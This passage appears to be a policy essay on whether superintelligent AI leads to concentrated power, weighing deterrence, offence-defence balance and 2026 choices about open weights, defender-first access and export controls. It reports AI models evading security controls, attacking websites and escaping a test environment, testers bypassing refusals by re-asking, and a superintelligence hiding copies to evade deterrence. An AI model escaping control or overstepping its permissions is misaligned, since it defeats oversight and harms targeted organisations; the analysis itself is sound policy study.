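Secret attacks are harder when rivals monitor each other, because the attacker has to escape notice at every step. If preparations take 20 steps and rivals have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each one, they have a 64 per cent chance of noticing at least one. Larger attacks are harder to hide because they need more steps and more participants. Human participants can also reveal a plan, as Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes, but copies of one AI system with the same goals might never do so.

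Coalitions can deter attacks. If ten equal actors have agreed to punish any aggressor, an attacker has to expect a war against the other nine. Niou and Ordeshook found that fear of being next can hold such a coalition together. But the threat won't deter an attacker if it can defeat all nine at once, or if nobody can tell who attacked, which can happen among a hundred actors but not between two.

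A superintelligent system might find ways around deterrence. It could move its factories underground or into space, where rivals couldn't watch them, and develop a weapon that nobody was looking for. If it kept enough hidden copies of itself, retaliation would threaten it less. The actors might agree to keep their AI below the level needed to do these things. Deterrence would then work much as it does between states, though the actors would still have to check that nobody was cheating.

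Deterrence doesn't work on people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive weapons even if police were certain to catch every attacker. It could keep the peace among five cautious governments but fail among five million people with the same weapon.

### Can everyone copy the winning strategy?

Even without an attack, power would become concentrated if some actors were better than others at gaining it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a condition under which this would not happen. The condition is that for any strategy an AI system with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources would have an analogous strategy that gained them about as much influence. If the system builds robot factories, the people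 can have their own AI do the same, and the two sides differ only in what they eventually use the factories for.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In a game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

Suppose people with good intentions control 90 per cent of the world's resources and a machine with bad goals controls 10 per cent. If both always earn the same return, the shares stay at 90 and 10. Christiano intended this assumption of equal returns as a step in arguments about AI safety. Wei Dai replied that it is better to think of it as a goal, because people would have to work to make it true.

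The assumption covers only actors with "similar resources", so it doesn't imply that a small group can keep up with a large one. In the 60:40 contest with m = 2, both sides follow the same strategy and the leader still gets nearly everything. Copying a rival's strategy preserves the shares only if each actor's gains are proportional to its size.

Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that followed their wishes closely might repeat their mistakes, while a rival AI without human owners would not. Christiano answers that people don't need to choose the strategy themselves. They can ask their AI to gain resources that they will be free to use later, and let it work out how. This seems a good answer as long as their AI is as capable as the rival and they can trust it.

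Another difficulty is that people want to spend some of their wealth now. Christiano thinks this gives a more patient rival only a one-time advantage. If the people in the example spend half their resources on themselves and invest the rest, the ratio falls from 90:10 to 45:10. They then have 82 per cent of everything invested for the long term, and they keep that share. But suppose they instead spend a fifth of their returns every year while the machine spends a hundredth. With returns of 5 per cent, their share falls from 90 to 78 per cent after a century and to 9 per cent after five centuries. Impatience could therefore be a small problem or a decisive one, depending on whether people keep spending their returns.

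Actors may be unable to copy a rival's strategy in time, or unwilling to copy it at all. The victim of a successful surprise attack can't respond with the same attack. People need food and clean air, so they can't release a poison as freely as a machine could. They may also refuse to gain power by lying or exploiting others, even if their rivals do.

### Actors that value only expansion

Competition can lead to waste that everybody would prefer to avoid, as in an arms race. An agreement can prevent this waste if the actors trust each other to keep to it. A harder problem arises if one actor's goals make it more competitive. The extreme case, which some writers call a locust, is an actor that values expansion for its own sake and has no further use for what it acquires.

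Imagine two actors from Earth who are settling the universe, and suppose that burning up a whole galaxy as fuel would make their ships 1 per cent faster. An actor that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even for making paperclips, would refuse. One that valued only expansion would burn every galaxy it reached. At about 0.9c, its ships would arrive at a galaxy a billion light-years away some 11 million years before the other actor's. Because both started from the same place, it would be first to nearly everything. (If they had started far apart, being 1 per cent faster would gain it only about 3 per cent more space.)

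The slower actor can't copy the strategy of burning galaxies without giving up what it wanted them for. It can't persuade the other actor to stop either, because the other actor loses nothing it cares about by burning them. The two might still agree on a border. War would slow expansion, so an actor that valued only expansion would have some reason to avoid it, though an actor that valued conquest for its own sake would not.

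Nobody would have to design such an actor. If AI systems varied and those that valued growth for its own sake grew slightly faster, they would gradually control a larger share of resources. It is less clear how bad this would be. These systems would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and compete with each other, and perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. But it is hard to see how unlimited competition would reward leisure or concern for the weak.

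One reply is that strong defence would limit the loss, because careful actors could hold what they had already settled. One commenter's personal estimate is that defence has about an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage in space, so doing nothing to stop expansionist actors would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. This leaves out whatever the expansionists reach first. If defence is strong but they are first to 30 per cent of the resources, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 per cent.

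The same commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that someone could trigger vacuum decay, but didn't count this against the defence because triggering it gains nobody any resources. It would still be an unstoppable weapon of the kind that worries Bostrom, and settling more stars would give more actors the means to use it. If an independent actor at each of the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars could trigger vacuum decay, each actor's chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 100 trillion a year for the galaxy to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. A galaxy in which nobody can conquer anybody else could therefore still need very strict control over what its inhabitants do.

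### When peace costs more than war

Even if nobody attacks, the actors may have to spend a large part of their resources on deterring each other. As mentioned earlier, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, and its model of two identical states shows why. The attacker's chance of winning is

p = bA / (bA + D)

where A and D are the forces of the attacker and defender, and b is the number of defending units that one attacking unit can match. (This b is different from m, the decisiveness of a contest.) The value of b affects how much a state gains by arming more heavily than its rival:

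| b | Attacker's chance with equal forces | Increase if the attacker has 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 1/3 | 25% | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 50% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 75% | 1.7 points |
| 9 | 90% | 0.8 points |

As b rises, each state needs a larger army to deter an attack, until neither can afford one large enough and war becomes unavoidable. If war comes when b is near 1, both sides arm very heavily, because extra forces improve their chances most at that point. At b = 9, attacking first matters much more than having a larger army, so both spend less. After the war, the winner has no rival and needs no more weapons.

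Japan's wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries fit this account. Hundreds of warlords fought for more than a hundred years because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better organisation then let three successive leaders unify the country, and a long peace followed. Similarly, after more than two centuries of war between rival Chinese states, improved siege weapons helped the state of Qin conquer the rest of China in nine years.

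In these cases life improved because power stopped being divided, so the finding gives no reason to expect that several superintelligent actors could coexist comfortably when offence is strong. The finding also has limits that matter for machines. If the states are perfectly patient and victory is worth its cost, they spend everything they have on arms once war is unavoidable, and a stronger offence no longer helps them. If war would cost more than victory is worth, as it might between nuclear powers, neither side attacks, whatever the value of b.

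Real leaders also misjudge b. Japan expected a quick victory in Korea in 1592, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941. Both faced years of terrible fighting instead. Two states that united by agreement would save just as much on weapons without fighting first.

### One ruler or many?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of having goals that fit with human ones. A single ruling system would therefore probably not be friendly, but in a large population about a tenth would be, and people could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

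The thought experiment works only if the systems' goals are largely independent. With ten independent systems, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is friendly. If developers trained all ten in the same way, the systems might all be friendly or all be hostile, and having ten systems instead of one would barely raise the chance that any is friendly.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the systems might fight each other for a long time, causing human casualties. The danger to people depends on the offence-defence balance. One friendly system may be enough to protect people from nine hostile ones if defence is strong. But if offence is strong, one hostile system may be enough to kill everyone, and at least one system in a group of ten is almost certain to be hostile.

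The case for having many actors also depends heavily on how likely a single ruler is to be friendly. In the earlier calculation, ten actors with an unstoppable weapon had a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century. That is better than a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler, but much worse than a 90 per cent chance. Progress in making AI systems reliably friendly would therefore weaken the case for having many of them.

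Some people who expect offence to stay strong think that a few governments should control the most dangerous uses of superintelligence, and that this might be tolerable for everyone else. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a thousandth of it would equal everything the world produces today. Rulers who cared only slightly about others could then afford to give everybody a good life. The others would find it hard to overrule a ruler who did care, because each would have weapons that could ruin the rest. North Korea's nuclear weapons similarly protect it from the far stronger United States.

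The weakness of this argument is that the kind ruler would have to protect civilians by threatening a war that would probably kill them. The other rulers might doubt that someone who cared about civilians would carry out the threat. The argument also requires at least two rulers with such weapons, who in the earlier calculation have an 18 per cent chance of disaster within a century. Having a single ruler would remove the danger of war between rulers, but nobody could then object if that ruler was cruel.

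Also, no one could correct a single ruler's mistakes. Suppose each ruler has a 20 per cent chance of adopting a disastrous policy. On average, a fifth of people would live under that policy whether there was one ruler or ten. But ten independent rulers would all adopt it only about one time in ten million, so people could nearly always see a better policy elsewhere and demand it or move there. Under one ruler, they would have no other policy to compare it with. A ruler able to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence could probably also stop anyone from removing it. Close surveillance might also drive some people to extremism, enlarging the group it was meant to control.

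If several rulers survive long enough to learn that divided power is too dangerous, they can still unite, but a single ruler who turns out badly might never allow power to be divided again.

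## Should advanced AI capabilities be spread, restricted or centralised?

Spreading advanced AI makes it harder for one actor to end up with everything, but it also gives more people the means to attack. Restricting it keeps those means from most potential attackers but leaves the few who have it further ahead of everyone else. The better choice depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and on whether leads tend to grow or shrink.

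In 2026 developers and governments began deciding whether to spread, restrict or centralise the capabilities of real models, mainly because the models had become so good at cyberattacks. Their experience is limited to software and to systems well short of superintelligence, but it gives some idea of how long a restriction lasts and how much defenders get done in the meantime.

### Open-weight release

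In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists as benefits that users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and that the developer can't change or withdraw it once they depend on it. If a country relies on a foreign company's closed model, the company can still change or withdraw it.

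Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument is strongest when defences spread as fast as the attacks they stop.

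Attackers use open models too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't monitor or ban those users, or take the model back.

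Open weights may also equalise power less than they seem to. If two countries run the same free model, but the first has 60 per cent of the chips and the second has 40, the first can run one and a half times as many copies. In a contest with m = 2, it would win 69 per cent of the time. Publishing weights removes a lead in AI quality only if the leader publishes its own, and the leader has the least reason to do so.

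### How far behind are open models?

The best open models trail the best closed ones, and this lag limits how long a restriction can keep a capability out of general circulation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, which can be set beside AISI's:

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
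| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer networks than tasks. In May, Epoch AI measured the general gap at eight points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

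These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch's May estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months rather than four. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often access open models through outside companies, which may not run them properly.

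Government tests also suggest that the strongest closed models are well ahead of open ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the best closed American models. Kimi K3 then replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model, and a joint British and American test found a similar gap, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Kimi K3 nevertheless helped with attacks without objecting.

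The lag could easily change. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

### Staged release

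A developer can use this lag to warn defenders before publishing a model. Before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reviewed the model's security and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

Whether delaying a model's release helps depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If a developer waits six months and defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, a quarter are left when the model comes out. If repairing half takes them a year, 71 per cent are left. Staged release therefore makes sense when the attacker's advantage is temporary and defenders use the extra time.

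A developer's delay also ends as soon as a competitor publishes an equally good model. If ten companies have such models and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so the change in their behaviour in late 2026 was important. Alibaba released the newest model in its Qwen series without the full weights. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, DeepSeek announced that it may stop publishing models at or above the frontier in a dangerous field unless its own analysis finds a margin of safety.

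Outsiders would have to trust that analysis. The same report cites a count of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, with safety results published for only 3.6 per cent of them.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to make staged release routine. American developers want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The institute would grant this exemption to those that release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. It thinks this would stop China from dominating the market for open models, but admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they have to be good enough to attract users and safe enough to publish.

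### Defenders first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders without releasing it to the public. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In September OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group.

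The policy assumes that the same capability helps defenders more if they get it first. Some early results support this. In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

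Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
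| Repaired | 629 |

Nearly seven months after the project began, maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That period is as long as the longest lag in AISI's 2026 estimate, and the share is far below the half that the 20-flaw example required. The final share will be higher, because many reports are recent and Anthropic misses some repairs in its count. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

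Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws with a model that was already public. This suggests that paying more people to maintain open-source software might protect it more than an even better tool for finding flaws would.

Schneier (2026) criticised Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic replies that releasing the details before users have installed the repairs would help attackers. It instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that people can later check that it hasn't altered its description.

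Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined these records for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard then listed 421 repairs, but its detailed record showed only 202. Among the flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that it had counted many reports twice (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The disputed figures don't cast much doubt on the Firefox result, since Mozilla repaired those flaws itself, but they are a good reason to count repairs rather than discoveries.

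Repairs can also help attackers, as Chauvin warned. Mozilla's repairs are visible in its public source code before the next version of Firefox reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned these repairs into working attacks within that window for six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who find more flaws therefore also have to deliver the repairs faster.

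Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access by June. A government could also use these tools to break into other countries' networks. Countries without access have more reason to build their own.

### Keeping models and chips from spreading

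In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating AI somewhat like nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, perhaps by using chips that report their location. Developers would protect their weights from theft and make their models refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA should refuse orders for known pathogens.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and argues that the threat of sabotage would restrain the great powers. A few actors would then hold advanced AI, rather than one. This approach suits a world in which offence is strong and a small group could do enormous damage, provided that the group cannot get what it needs elsewhere.

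Like uranium, chips can be produced in only a few places, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

Restricting access to chips is a poor way to stop small attackers. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer hardware matched the best models within about a year. A shortage of chips hinders a country much more if it wants to train a leading model or run millions of copies of one. Chip controls may therefore do more to preserve a country's lead than to prevent crime or terrorism.

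Both leading AI powers moved towards restriction in 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it could not otherwise comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, but officials seemed to believe someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

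In October China's commerce ministry published a draft, not yet in force, that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that it would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and perhaps any model considered "world-leading". Ding and Anderson quote an analyst who says Beijing increasingly sees such models as strategic assets. A rule written to stop attackers can therefore also protect a national lead, and a rival may find it hard to tell which purpose matters more.

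### One project

Governments could go further and put the most advanced AI under a single project. This could be a national project, like the Manhattan-style programme that the US congressional commission recommended. Aschenbrenner argued for a similar project, partly to prevent theft by foreign spies. An international project would put several governments in charge, as America's postwar plan for atomic energy would have done.

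The case for a single project is strongest if offence is very strong or if racing makes developers careless. Fewer projects also give thieves fewer targets. If thieves have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one project, the annual chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent with five projects and 10 per cent with one, although every spy would then concentrate on that project.

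A national project ends competition at home but not abroad. Foreign governments might see it as an attempt to gain a monopoly, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such attempts. An international project avoids this only if every country capable of competing joins, and if inspectors can find any country that continues competing in secret.

A single project also creates the concentration of power that a race might have produced, so its safety depends on who controls it. One option is to require several governments to approve each important decision. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 20 per cent chance of coming under a leader who would misuse the project. The chance of misuse is 20 per cent if one government controls the project, but about 0.7 per cent if four of the five must agree. However, any two governments could then block a defence that the others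 urgently needed. Voting rules also offer little protection if the computers are all in one country and its soldiers can seize them.

### Sharing access or benefits

The owner of a powerful model can let others use it, or share what it earns, while keeping the weights. Similarly, under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls responsible openness and fair access to computing power and data essential for countries like his.

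Sharing access is appealing when offence is strong, because the owner can watch for attacks and cut off anyone who attempts one. But that control also makes access unreliable for everyone else. In June 2026, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision by a government they had no influence over. A country that ran its hospitals or air defences on a model that others could cut off would be taking a serious risk.

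Sharing benefits is even safer for the owner, but does less to divide power. A country that receives a tenth of the profits gets richer but is no better able to object if the payments stop. A promise to share is more credible while the recipients control something the owner needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines. A superintelligence that could replace those machines would remove that protection when the promise mattered most.

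Shared access can also leak capabilities, since customers can copy a model from its answers. The Manhattan Institute reports that fear of such copying is one reason leading American developers don't publish even their older models. These leaks help followers catch up, but they also make access harder to restrict.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that make defence easier, instead of accelerating everything or slowing everything down. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air, earlier detection of diseases and software that is much harder to break into.

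If this works, it reduces the danger of spreading AI without giving anyone control over everyone else. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If cleaner air and other measures prevent half of those infections, each person infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. If they prevent 70 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out.

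The proposal depends on being able to tell defence from offence, which is the second variable in Jervis's theory. Air filters are clearly defensive, since nobody can attack with them. But AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and even a missile shield can make attacking safer for its owner. Project Glasswing also speeds up defence, but one company chooses who takes part, whereas Buterin prefers protection that doesn't depend on a central authority.

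Defences can be slow to build. People can copy a model in a day, while refitting a country's schools and offices with better ventilation would take years. Much of the benefit goes to people other than a building's owner, so governments would probably have to pay. Better defences also do little to stop a leader who outgrows everyone without attacking.

In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin accepted that speeding up defence might not be enough if superintelligence arrived quickly. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done by AI and, as a last resort, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Governments would need strong control over chips to do that, which shows how hard it is to rely on decentralised defence alone.

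### Four combinations

The policies suit different combinations of the offence-defence balance and the behaviour of leads:

| | Leads grow | Leads shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Offence favoured | Joint control by several governments, with shared benefits. Main risk: someone captures the project, or rivals fight before they agree | Non-proliferation and defender-first access, while defences improve. Main risk: capabilities leak before defenders are ready |
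| Defence favoured | Wide access to models and chips, including open weights. Main risk: whoever has the most chips outgrows the others anyway | Open release by default. Main risk: an exceptional weapon for which nobody has a defence |

When leads in AI shrink over time, restricting access works only temporarily. Restriction is also less dangerous in that case, because the few who have access are unlikely to stay ahead permanently. Its value depends mainly on whether defenders use the delay well. When defence is strong, wider access makes few new attacks possible and helps keep power divided.

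The choice is hardest when offence is strong and leads grow over time. Open release could give thousands of people weapons that nobody can stop, while ordinary restriction could let whoever is ahead take control of the world. Joint control is meant to avoid both outcomes, but it requires the leader to give up its advantage while it still has one. A leader might agree if it feared sabotage or was unsure of winning, but once it was sure, the others would have little to offer it.

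Nobody knows which of the four combinations will apply to superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lead to ineffective policies, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. One argument for caution is that a developer can publish a model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published. Suppose releasing a model too early would do 20 times as much harm as a year's delay, and the year would reveal whether offence was favoured. Waiting would then be worthwhile if the chance that offence was favoured exceeded 5 per cent.

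That argument is weaker when leads grow, because the effects of waiting may also be irreversible. A company can still use a model it hasn't released. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview from the public but used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. If a company used a restricted superintelligence to design better chips, robots and successors, it could gain a permanent lead during a delay meant to protect everyone. A delay is safer for the balance of power if it also limits how the developer uses the model internally.

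### Software and pathogens

A government can set different policies for different AI capabilities. Staged release and giving defenders access first suit software fairly well, because the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it, and companies can deliver repairs quickly. The Glasswing figures show that this is harder in practice, but the main obstacles are shortages of staff and money and slow updates, which governments and companies know how to improve.

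A few months' notice helps defenders much less against pathogens. A laboratory might use the time to design a vaccine, but it would not know which virus an attacker would choose, and production would still be slow. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would therefore be a strong candidate for long-term restriction, even if the same developer published its other work. Meanwhile, governments could build the broad defences that Buterin favours.

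Developers may be able to separate dangerous skills from useful ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, told reporters that removing offensive material from training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness. If developers could do this reliably, they could share most of the economic value of AI without giving attackers dangerous skills.

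Removing dangerous material from a model's training data would probably work better for pathogens than for software. Few people need detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, while anyone who repairs software has to understand how it can fail. In either field, someone with the model's weights and the missing material might be able to restore the removed capability through further training.

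### If AI systems do not obey

All these policies assume that whoever has an AI system decides what it does. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Kimi K3 also escaped from an AISI test environment, though it did not try to break into other organisations' websites. The Anthropic and OpenAI models had closed weights, so restricting access to a model doesn't by itself prevent this kind of harm.

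If superintelligent systems reliably obeyed their owners, the main questions would be how many owners there should be and whether others could restrain them. If the systems didn't obey, spreading them would give more of them a chance to escape, while a single project might leave an escaped system far ahead of any rival. Sharing profits or votes wouldn't restrain such systems, so it would be more useful to delay building them anywhere until developers could control them.

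One advantage of closed weights is that the developer can withdraw a model from all its customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the government's order arrived. Nobody could do that with an open model already running on thousands of private computers, or with a closed model that had copied itself elsewhere.
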